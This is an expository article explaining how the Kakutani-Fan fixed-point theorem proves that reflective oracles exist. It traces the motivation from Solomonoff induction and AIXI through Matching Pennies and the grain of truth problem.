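# Fixed-Point Theorems and Reflective Oracles: From AIXI to Later Theories of Agents

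## Background: why agents that model each other need fixed points

A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x, and a fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which such a point must exist. Economists have relied on one of these theorems, Kakutani's, since John Nash used it to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Since 2015, a small group of researchers has applied the same mathematics to the theory of idealised agents. Each agent has to reason about a world that contains other agents, who are also reasoning about that agent. Each agent's best prediction therefore depends on the other agents' predictions, and a consistent set of predictions is a fixed point of that dependence.

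Two theories rely on this idea. The first is the theory of reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. The second is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Mathematicians have been writing proofs of fixed-point theorems in a form that software can check and storing them in shared libraries. This raises the question of whether one library theorem could support both theories, and how much of each would remain to be proved. The theory of reflective oracles grew out of a problem with AIXI, an older model of an ideal agent that builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

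### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff's problem was to predict the next symbol of a sequence with no prior knowledge of its source. Take a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where p runs over the programs that make U print x (the star means that anything may follow) and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short descriptions get most of the weight. A thousand alternating zeros and ones have a short program. A thousand particular coin flips almost certainly do not. The predicted probability of the symbol a after x is M(xa)/M(x).

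There is a Bayesian way to write the same thing. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out, M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, with larger weights for simpler ones. A semimeasure is a probability distribution that may leak: some of the probability can vanish, because a program may loop for ever and print nothing more. Lower semicomputable means that an algorithm can approach the value from below, through better and better lower bounds, without ever indicating how close it has come. Every computable distribution is in this class.

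Suppose the data come from a computable distribution μ. Then μ is one of the terms in the average, so ξ(x) is at least w·μ(x) for a fixed positive weight w. A 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ with probability one. They also converge quickly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound of E + O(√E) on the total number of errors, where E is the number that a predictor that already knew μ would make. Both results depend on μ having positive weight in the average.

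Marcus Hutter added actions to this picture in 2000. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give AIXI's choice at step k, for an agent with a lifetime of m steps, in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

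The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting again, now to programs q that act as environments. It adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards. The bracket is the sum of the rewards still to come. The alternating maxima and sums form a plan in which the agent picks the best action at each future step and averages over what the environment might do next. AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because programs that disagree with the history so far drop out of the last sum. AIXI is thus the policy that maximises expected reward in a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments.

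None of this is computable, and finding a faster method than running every program would not change that. For any computable rule for predicting bits, someone can write a program that applies the rule to everything printed so far, finds a bit to which the rule assigns a probability below two thirds, and prints that bit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the rule never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that a Bayesian agent usually needs more computational power than its environment has.

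AIXI is further out still. Leike and Hutter proved that in its standard form it is not even limit-computable, meaning that no algorithm produces successive guesses at its actions that eventually settle on the right one. Part of the difficulty is that two actions may have exactly equal value. Choosing between them is easy, but finding out that they are tied is hard. (An agent content to come within some small ε of the best value avoids the problem, and Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable one.)

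An environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the first one's hypothesis class. If the rewards depend on what the second agent does, no program generates them, and no algorithm approximates their probabilities from below. The mixture therefore gives the true environment no weight, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) concluded in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic because they stand outside the world they act on, like someone playing a video game.

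One possible repair for this problem is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. They considered a very simple environment that echoes each action back to the agent, and showed that for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never converge to this rule. However, an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. Even so, the theorem that made Solomonoff induction attractive no longer applies, and only partial results replace it.

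### Two programs that know each other's source code

The difficulty is not specific to AIXI. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) isolate it in *Reflective Oracles* with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and memory, and each has the other's source code.

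If two programs each try to predict the other in the obvious way, by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a choice. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned from what Westley must think Vizzini thinks.

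Analysing the opponent's program without running it does not help either. Both programs are deterministic, so the first must always play heads or always play tails. If it plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. The first predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. So no method can let both players predict each other perfectly if each acts on its prediction. The economist Ken Binmore had made a similar point in 1987, arguing that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

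Giving the players more computing power doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program ever stops. A player with this oracle could predict every ordinary program, including those that loop. But the opponent has the oracle too, and the oracle can't in general decide whether programs that use it stop. A stronger oracle could decide this for programs that use the first one, but not for all programs that use the stronger oracle. Logicians call this sequence of increasingly strong oracles the arithmetical hierarchy, and every oracle in it has the same limitation.

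Game theory's long-standing answer is to let the players randomise. If each plays heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium, and Matching Pennies has only this one. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano accept this answer but object that classical game theory uses an explicit list of players, as if players were a special kind of object. In the real world, players are as much a part of the environment as rocks or clouds. The three researchers wanted an agent that reasons about its environment as a whole and can handle any opponent the environment contains.

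For agents that learn, the same demand is called the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each starting with a prior over the others' strategies and acting optimally on it. If each prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do (the grain of truth), play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Such priors are hard to find because they need a class of strategies that is wide enough to be interesting and that also contains the optimal strategy of a player who is uncertain which member of the class the opponent follows.

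Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to any prior over the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each strategy cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property because the best reply then falls outside the class. Admitting every strategy doesn't work either, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, because there are uncountably many strategies and no prior can give each one positive weight. For classes between these extremes, the literature up to 2016 consisted largely of impossibility results.

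### From Brouwer to Kakutani and Fan

Matching Pennies can be described with a single number p, the probability that the first player plays heads. If p is above 1/2, the second player does best to play tails, and the first player, who wants to match, then does best to play tails too. These two steps map p to 0. If p is below 1/2, they map it to 1. A consistent prediction would be a value of p that this map sends to itself.

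Brouwer's theorem is the basic tool for finding such values. Let K be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of the n-dimensional space ℝⁿ, and let f be a continuous function from K to K. Then there is a point x in K with f(x) = x. Compact here means closed and bounded, and convex means K contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The proof is short on the interval [0,1] but much harder in higher dimensions. On the interval, let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f takes values in [0,1], g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in the interval, and at that point f(x) = x. The graph of f runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal. The cosine function, for example, maps [0,1] into itself and crosses the diagonal near 0.739.

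The hypotheses all matter. On the whole real line, x + 1 has no fixed point. On the interval without its endpoints, neither does x². A quarter turn of a circle moves every point, and a circle is not convex. And the map from Matching Pennies is not continuous:

- f(p) = 1 for p below 1/2
- f(p) = 0 for p above 1/2

The graph of f stays at 1 until x = 1/2, then jumps to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so f has no fixed point. Setting f(1/2) to 0 or 1 doesn't change this. Setting f(1/2) = 1/2 would create a fixed point, but nothing in the definition of a best reply favors that value.

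When p is exactly 1/2, the second player is indifferent between heads and tails, so every mixture of them is a best reply, and the first player's best answers to those mixtures cover the whole interval. The map's value at 1/2 should therefore be the set F(1/2) = [0,1]. This adds a vertical segment to the graph that fills the jump and meets the diagonal at 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem generalizes this repair. Let K be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of ℝⁿ. Suppose F assigns to each point x of K a nonempty convex subset F(x) of K. Suppose also that F has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x). Then some point x of K belongs to its own set F(x).

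The jump at 1/2 shows why F needs both conditions. If F(1/2) contains only the endpoints 0 and 1, the graph is closed, but F(1/2) is not convex and F has no fixed point. If F(1/2) contains only 1, it is convex, but the graph is not closed, because it contains the points (1/2 + 1/n, 0) and not their limit (1/2, 0). F again has no fixed point. Both conditions hold only when F(1/2) is the whole interval [0, 1]. Brouwer's theorem is the special case of Kakutani's in which every F(x) is a single point. One standard proof derives Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's by approximating F with continuous functions, taking a fixed point of each, and using compactness and the closed graph to show that a limit of these points is a fixed point of F.

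Matching Pennies needs only a couple of numbers, but a device that answers questions about every possible program needs a number for each of infinitely many questions, so ℝⁿ is too small. In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg separately extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions. Glicksberg, in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952), wanted the extension for games with a continuous range of moves. In the Kakutani–Fan theorem, K is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. As before, if F has nonempty convex values and a closed graph, then it has a fixed point.

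Being a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space is a fairly mild requirement. A topological vector space is a vector space with a topology in which addition and scaling are continuous. Hausdorff means that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and locally convex means that every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex one. Unlike in finite dimensions, closed and bounded sets in these spaces are not automatically compact. However, the set of all infinite sequences of numbers in [0, 1] is compact if convergence means convergence in each position separately. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a space of this kind.

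All three theorems guarantee only that a fixed point exists. They give no procedure for finding one, and there may be many. For example, the function f(x) = x on [0,1] satisfies Brouwer's hypotheses, and every point of [0,1] is a fixed point.

### Fixed points in logic

Logic and computability theory have their own fixed-point theorems, and the shared name can cause confusion. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for every computable transformation f of programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). A program can therefore contain and use its own source code. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for sentences. If a formal theory includes enough arithmetic, then for any property φ it can express, there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves "ψ holds if and only if φ holds of the code of ψ". When φ is the property "is not provable", ψ is Gödel's sentence.

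These theorems involve no continuity, compactness or convexity, and they serve a different purpose, which is to create self-reference. For example, Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can be written to run itself and then return the opposite bit. There is no paradox, because the program calls itself for ever and returns nothing. The theorem also guarantees a program that, instead of running itself, asks an oracle whether it returns 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. But it does not show that the oracle has a consistent answer to give. Always answering 0 or always answering 1 would be wrong, while answering with a fair coin flip is consistent. Proving that consistent answers exist for all programs at once takes a topological theorem. *Reflective Oracles* uses the infinite-dimensional Kakutani theorem for this, and Kleene's theorem to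 let programs refer to each other.

Unresolved self-reference can lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five dollars or ten, and that first searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it searches long enough, it takes the five, because it finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. That statement is only vacuously true, because the agent does not take the ten. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's results and also rests on the diagonal lemma.

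### Proof assistants and proof libraries

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of a logic. A mathematician writes the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. In well-known proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL4, a small core program does the final checking, so a bug elsewhere in the system is unlikely to let an invalid proof through. The software checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person still has to read a formal definition of, say, a reflective oracle to judge whether it matches the one in the research paper.

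A proof library is a collection of such checked definitions and theorems, organised so that later proofs can cite them. The largest for Lean is Mathlib. Citing a library theorem is stricter than citing a textbook because the hypotheses have to match exactly. If a library contains Brouwer's theorem for the closed ball in ℝⁿ, a user who needs a fixed point of a set-valued map on an infinite product of intervals must formally prove every step in between.

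## How Kakutani's theorem proves that reflective oracles exist

Fallenstein and colleagues define reflective oracles in terms of probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can also flip a coin with any rational bias and call an oracle O on a pair (M, p). Here M is itself a probabilistic oracle machine, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle returns one bit. Roughly, a 1 means that M outputs 1 with probability at least p, and a 0 means that the probability is at most p.

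If the probability is exactly p, both statements are true and the oracle may return either, at random if necessary. Otherwise it has no freedom:

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p)=1)=1$$

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p)=0)=1$$

Here M^O() is the machine M running with access to O. This access creates the difficulty, because M's behaviour depends on O's answers while O's answers have to describe M's behaviour. An oracle is reflective if both implications hold for every pair (M, p) in which M halts with probability one and outputs 0 or 1. Machines that may run for ever need a small amendment, given below. Separate calls to O are independent random events, even when they repeat the same question. A table of the probability that O answers 1 for each pair therefore describes the oracle completely.

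Suppose M flips a fair coin and outputs the result. A reflective oracle answers 1 for every p below 1/2 and 0 for every p above it. Another machine can find M's output probability to any accuracy, without running M, by querying the oracle and repeatedly halving the interval. It can never confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2, because the oracle may give any answer when p is 1/2. The definition avoids contradicting itself by leaving that answer open.

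### The liar machine

The program that asks the oracle about itself and then does the opposite is a version of the liar paradox. In the notation just introduced, it is

$$M^O() = 1 - O(M, 1/2)$$

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 on (M, 1/2). Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the first condition would force x = 1, and then 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the second condition would force x = 0, and then 1 − x would be 1, again a contradiction. So x must be 1/2, where neither condition applies. As Leike and colleagues note, every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by flipping a fair coin.

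For other machines, the coin may be biased. If a machine N returns 1 − O(N, 0.3), the same argument shows that N must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

For some other machines, the oracle can answer in more than one valid way. Let T return O(T, 1/2), so that it repeats the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 1, so the answer is right. Always answering 0 is also right, and so is answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. No other probability of answering 1 works. For example, if the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.8, T would output 1 with probability 0.8, and the first condition would then require the oracle to answer 1 every time.

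A single machine gives one such condition, which a little algebra can solve. But a machine may query the oracle about a second machine, which queries it about a thousand others, some of which query it about the first. A reflective oracle has to satisfy infinitely many of these conditions at once, and the Kakutani–Fan theorem proves that such an oracle exists.

### Two tables and a map between them

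The existence proof begins by separating what the oracle answers from what the machines do. A candidate consists of two tables. The entry query(M, p) is a proposed probability that the oracle answers 1 on (M, p), and eval(M) is a proposed probability that M outputs 1. Every entry is a number in [0,1], and the tables may be nonsense. A candidate can have eval(M) = 0.9 for a machine that writes 0 and stops. The set of all candidates is

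$$A = [0,1]^{\mathcal{M}\times(\mathbb{Q}\cap[0,1])} \times [0,1]^{\mathcal{M}}$$

where 𝓜 is the set of machines. Fallenstein and colleagues count the contents of the tapes as part of the machine, so a machine halfway through a computation is a machine in its own right, with its own entries in the tables. One step of computation turns M into some other machine N. This bookkeeping trick does a lot of work later, because it lets every rule look only one step ahead.

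The set-valued map f takes a candidate (query, eval) to the set of all candidates (query′, eval′) that obey the following rules. The first is the threshold rule for the oracle's answers:

$$\text{query}'(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{eval}(M)>p\\ 0 & \text{if } \text{eval}(M)<p\\ \text{any value in }[0,1] & \text{if } \text{eval}(M)=p\end{cases}$$

The value of eval′(M) depends on what M does in its first step:

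- If M takes a deterministic step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ with probability 1 − r, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M halts, eval′(M) is 1 when the output is 1 and 0 when the output is 0. For any other output it may be any number in [0,1].
- If M calls the oracle on (M′, p) and becomes N on the answer 0 and N′ on the answer 1, then eval′(M) = (1 − q)·eval(N) + q·eval(N′), where q = query(M′, p).

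For the liar machine, ignoring the steps that write out the question, the last rule gives eval′(M) = 1 − q. At a fixed point, eval(M) = 1 − q and the threshold rule allows q, so both numbers are 1/2. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but applying f repeatedly may not reach it. Starting from (q, eval(M)) = (0, 0), the pair goes to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and this cycle repeats forever.

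### Checking the hypotheses

The set A is nonempty. It is a product of countably many copies of [0,1], with convergence in each entry separately, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which states that any product of compact spaces is compact. It is convex because averaging two tables entry by entry gives another table of numbers in [0,1]. The surrounding space of all real-valued tables is locally convex and Hausdorff. Wyeth and colleagues add that this space is metrizable, which the 2015 proof leaves implicit. This means that some distance function generates its topology, so closedness can be checked with sequences.

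Given a candidate (query, eval), each entry of the new tables is either fixed at one number or free to take any value in [0,1], whatever values the other entries take. The set f(query, eval) is therefore a product of single points and copies of [0,1], so it is nonempty, closed and convex.

This works only because the rules compute eval′ from the old table query, not from the new table query′. The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Player A flips a fair coin. Player B calls the oracle on (A, 1/2), where the oracle may randomise with any probability. If the answer is 0, B plays its third move. If the answer is 1, B calls the oracle again and plays its first or second move according to the new answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the three moves have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.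 Taking x = 1 gives (1, 0, 0), and x = 1/2 gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). No x produces the point halfway between them, (5/8, 1/8, 1/4), because playing the first move with probability 5/8 requires x ≈ 0.79, which gives the second move a probability of about 0.17. B's possible behaviours therefore form a curve that is not convex, so Kakutani's theorem would not apply to a map that sent each candidate to the behaviours some oracle could produce.

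The last hypothesis of Kakutani's theorem is that f has a closed graph. Suppose that the candidates (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval), and that members (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) of f(queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query′, eval′). We must show that (query′, eval′) belongs to f(query, eval). The rules for eval′ are equations built from sums and products of at most three entries, so they still hold in the limit. For the threshold rule, if eval(M) > p, then evalₙ(M) > p for all large enough n, so query′ₙ(M, p) = 1 for those n and query′(M, p) = 1. In the same way, if eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0. If eval(M) = p, the rule allows any value of query′(M, p), so any limit satisfies it. All the hypotheses therefore hold, and f has a fixed point.

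### What Brouwer's theorem can and cannot do here

The proof needs a set-valued theorem because of the threshold rule, which jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) passes p, much as the best reply jumps in Matching Pennies. The rules for eval′ are continuous once a value is chosen for machines that halt with a meaningless output. Always answering ties with a fair coin would give the liar machine a consistent answer, but not N, the machine that asks about the threshold 0.3, because N needs an answer of 0.7 at its tie. The fixed point therefore has to determine the tie-breaking probabilities along with the other values.

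Brouwer's theorem also applies only in finitely many dimensions, and A has infinitely many. The kind of approximation used to derive Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's gets around both obstacles. Suppose we replace the jump with a steep ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 as eval(M) goes from p − 1/n to p + 1/n, keep only the first n entries of the tables, and set the rest to 0. This gives a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. As n grows, some subsequence of these fixed points converges, and since each rule involves only a handful of entries, the limit satisfies every rule exactly. Brouwer's theorem and a compactness argument are therefore enough to prove that exact reflective oracles exist. Citing the Kakutani–Fan theorem makes it unnecessary to take this limit explicitly.

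Conversely, the post *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) derives Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles. In simplified form, the argument takes a continuous map g from the n-dimensional cube to itself and constructs n programs. The i-th program uses the oracle to look up the output probabilities of all n programs, feeds them into g, and outputs 1 with a probability equal to the i-th coordinate of the result. A reflective oracle gives these programs consistent output probabilities, and those n numbers are a fixed point of g. (If g is not computable, an extra oracle has to store its values.) As a proof of Brouwer's theorem this is circular, as the post acknowledges, because the oracle's existence was proved using Kakutani's theorem. But it does suggest that any existence proof of this generality, not just the 2015 one, would need an argument strong enough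 to establish Brouwer's theorem.

### From the fixed point back to an oracle

Given a fixed point (query, eval), let O answer 1 on (M, p) with probability query(M, p). The threshold rule constrains these answers according to eval(M). We still need to show how eval(M) relates to M's actual behavior when it runs with O.

The argument is an induction on the number of steps t. For every machine M,

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O\text{ outputs }1\text{ within }t\text{ steps}) \;\le\; \text{eval}(M) \;\le\; 1-\mathbb{P}(M^O\text{ outputs }0\text{ within }t\text{ steps})$$

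For t = 0 this only says that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. For the next step, the rules make eval(M) an average of the eval values of the machines that M can turn into, weighted by the actual probabilities of turning into them. The bounds for those machines over t steps average out to the bounds for M over t + 1 steps. Letting t go to infinity gives

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1) \;\le\; \text{eval}(M) \;\le\; 1-\mathbb{P}(M^O()=0)$$

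If M halts with probability one and outputs a bit, the two ends are equal and eval(M) is M's true output probability. The threshold rule is then the same as the definition of a reflective oracle, which completes the proof.

### Machines that may never halt

If M can run for ever, the two ends of the inequality differ, and eval(M) lies somewhere in the gap. Consider a machine that calls the oracle on some fixed pair again and again until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability q, the machine sooner or later outputs 1. If q = 0, it never outputs anything. Its true output probability thus jumps from 1 to 0 as q reaches zero, and a proof that put true output probabilities into the map would lose the closed graph. The one-step rule amounts to

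$$\text{eval}(M) = q + (1-q)\,\text{eval}(M)$$

at a fixed point. For positive q this forces eval(M) = 1. For q = 0 it reads eval(M) = eval(M), and every number satisfies it.

When a machine might run for ever, the fixed point divides the probability that it never halts between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. Its eval value can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. If it is 0.36, the oracle answers exactly as if the machine output 1 with probability 0.36 and 0 with probability 0.64, so 0.06 of the remaining 0.2 is assigned to the output 1 and 0.14 to the output 0. Doing this at every point in a sequence turns a semimeasure, the kind of distribution in Solomonoff's theory whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, into a proper probability measure called its completion.

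The definition for such machines has two versions. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states the stricter one. For each machine and input, there must be a cutoff q inside the gap such that the oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q, and may randomise only at q. Wyeth and colleagues call these step reflective oracles. The definition that Leike and colleagues used in 2016 puts no constraint on answers inside the gap. For the machine above, their oracle could return 0 at p = 0.35 and 1 at p = 0.45. Wyeth and colleagues trace the stricter version to the 2015 paper. That paper states the looser conditions, but its proof constructs an oracle with a cutoff, eval(M).

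The difference matters when a machine searches for the completed probability by repeated halving. With the looser definition, the search can converge to different limits on different runs, so Leike and colleagues had to take the expected limit. With a step oracle, the search always converges to q. Even if it queries the oracle at q itself and gets a random answer, q is an endpoint of whichever half remains.

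A machine with access to the oracle can also output 1 with the completed probability, q. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* contains a procedure of roughly this form. The machine queries the oracle on whether q lies above or below 1/2, then flips a fair coin. On heads, it stops and outputs 1 if the answer was "above" and 0 if it was "below". On tails, it repeats the procedure on the half of the interval that contains q. For q = 0.3, the first round outputs 0 with probability 1/2. The second round, between 0 and 1/2, outputs 1 with probability 1/4, and later rounds add the remaining 0.05 to the probability of outputting 1. The procedure halts with probability one, no matter how likely the original machine was to run forever. Without an oracle, no algorithm can convert every program that may loop into one that always halts and agrees with the original wherever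 the original halts.

### Larger alphabets and typed symbols

The oracles described so far handle machines that output one bit, but Solomonoff induction needs hypotheses that produce infinite sequences. An early version of the formalism therefore let machines query the oracle about whether another machine's output begins with a given string with at least a given probability. The post *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* argued that this extension is unnecessary. In later papers, the machine takes the history so far as input and outputs only the next symbol. The probability of a long string is then the product of each symbol's probability given the symbols before it. The existence proof hardly changes, because a machine with a fixed input can be treated as another machine.

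With more than two symbols, the oracle's cutoffs can't be chosen independently. Two symbols need only one cutoff, because the probability of 0 is one minus the probability of 1. With symbols a, b and c, the oracle has to answer questions about each symbol, and each has its own cutoff. If a machine never halts, its gap for each symbol is the whole interval [0,1], so an oracle with independent cutoffs could assign probability 1 to each of a, b and c. Each probability lies within its gap, but they sum to 3, so they don't form a probability distribution.

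Wyeth and colleagues solved this by adding the requirement that the cutoffs for all the symbols sum to 1, and by building the requirement into the space of candidates. In their proof eval(M) is no longer a number. It is a point of the simplex, the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers, one per symbol, that sum to 1. For three symbols the simplex is a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one symbol. The space of candidates becomes

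$$K=[0,1]^{\mathcal{M}\times(\mathbb{Q}\cap[0,1])\times\mathcal{A}}\times(\Delta\mathcal{A})^{\mathcal{M}}$$

where 𝒜 is the alphabet and Δ𝒜 its simplex. Since a simplex is compact and convex, so is K. The new work lies in showing that the values of f are nonempty, because the rules for eval′ might have demanded points outside the simplex. They never do. A machine that halts with a valid output gives a corner of the simplex, and all the other rules take weighted averages of points that are already in it. The closed-graph argument then goes through separately for each symbol.

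A second change allows for different types of symbols. In a game, one player may choose from three moves and another from five, and the environment produces observations that are not moves. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all the alphabets, because a machine that produces moves may query a machine that produces observations, and separate oracles would have to answer questions about one another. They replace the simplex with a product of simplices, one for each type of symbol. This product is also compact and convex. If a question concerns moves and the machine outputs an observation, the oracle treats that output like a failure to halt and redistributes its probability among the moves.

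### One theorem, many oracles

The map f has many fixed points, and each gives a reflective oracle. The machine T that repeats the oracle's answer already allows three values. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example with a continuum of fixed points, in which two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with the probability that the other cooperates. They might both cooperate always, never, or 37 percent of the time, and a reflective oracle could report any of these accurately. Garrabrant proposed refining the definition so that the oracle picks mutual cooperation in such cases.

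Kakutani's theorem also applies when part of the oracle is fixed in advance. Given any oracle and any set R of queries, the full result in the 2015 paper guarantees a second oracle that satisfies the reflective conditions on R and agrees with the first everywhere else. The proof needs only one more rule, which sets query′(M, p) to the first oracle's value outside R. This rule is constant, so the convexity and closed-graph conditions still hold.

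The prescribed answers may be wrong. If we leave the liar machine's query out of R and prescribe the answer 1, the theorem still gives an oracle, but not one that is reflective on that query. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle is reflective everywhere if we prescribe answers only for a set of machines that call the oracle only about one another, and those answers are already consistent. The theorem then fills in the remaining answers without changing the prescribed ones. They compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

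The simplest case is a single machine that never halts and never calls the oracle. Any completion of it is consistent, so one can prescribe any probability measure whatever, including measures far beyond the reach of any algorithm, and some reflective oracle will contain it. No single oracle contains them all, because there are only countably many machines. This is also why some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, although Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is. (They describe the 2015 proof as non-constructive and note that it uses the axiom of choice. With only countably many table entries the axiom is avoidable, but the proof still gives no way of finding the oracle.)

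A machine that never calls the oracle and halts with probability one has the same output probabilities whichever reflective oracle is chosen. More generally, Wyeth and colleagues show that every computable probability measure is available to machines with access to any reflective oracle. Whether any other measure is available under all reflective oracles is an open question.

The choice matters in a game with several Nash equilibria, for instance, because the oracle determines which one the agents play. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) raises a related concern about systems whose forecasts influence the events they predict. Several forecasts may be self-fulfilling, and any rule for choosing among them can be used to steer the world towards a goal. Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the system report a set of values instead of one. This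 does not work for reflective oracles as currently defined, because although the values of f are sets, a machine that calls the oracle needs a single bit, drawn with a definite probability.

The agents must also share an oracle. If two players want to make the same choice, heads or tails, one reflective oracle may have both choosing heads and another may have both choosing tails. Each oracle is right about players who share it, but players with different oracles will mispredict each other. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and write that it is hard to see how to justify it for real players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or for the parts of a single mind.

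## What reflective oracles add to AIXI: the grain of truth results

Agents that learn need both an oracle that answers consistently and priors that contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues state the grain of truth requirement in a weaker and a stronger form.

Let 𝒫 be a class of strategies and 𝒢 a class of games. For player i, the game and the other players' strategies together make up an environment σᵢ, and the player's beliefs about that environment form a mixture ξᵢ. The pair (𝒫, 𝒢) contains a grain of truth if, for every player, every game in 𝒢 and every choice of the other players' strategies from 𝒫,

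$$\sigma_i \ll \xi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi^*_{\xi_i}\in\mathcal{P}$$

The symbol ≪ denotes absolute continuity, meaning that any event with probability zero under ξᵢ also has probability zero under σᵢ. The strategy π* maximises expected reward for a player who believes ξᵢ. Absolute continuity lets the player learn, and membership in 𝒫 keeps the player's strategy in the class that the other players consider.

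Absolute continuity requires more than learning to predict the next move, because it also covers events in the infinite future. Suppose an opponent plays heads with probability 0.3 in every round, and the player starts with a uniform prior over all biases between 0 and 1. The player will soon predict the next move well. But the long-run share of heads is certain to be 0.3, and the prior assigns probability zero to that exact value, so absolute continuity fails and the prior has no grain of truth.

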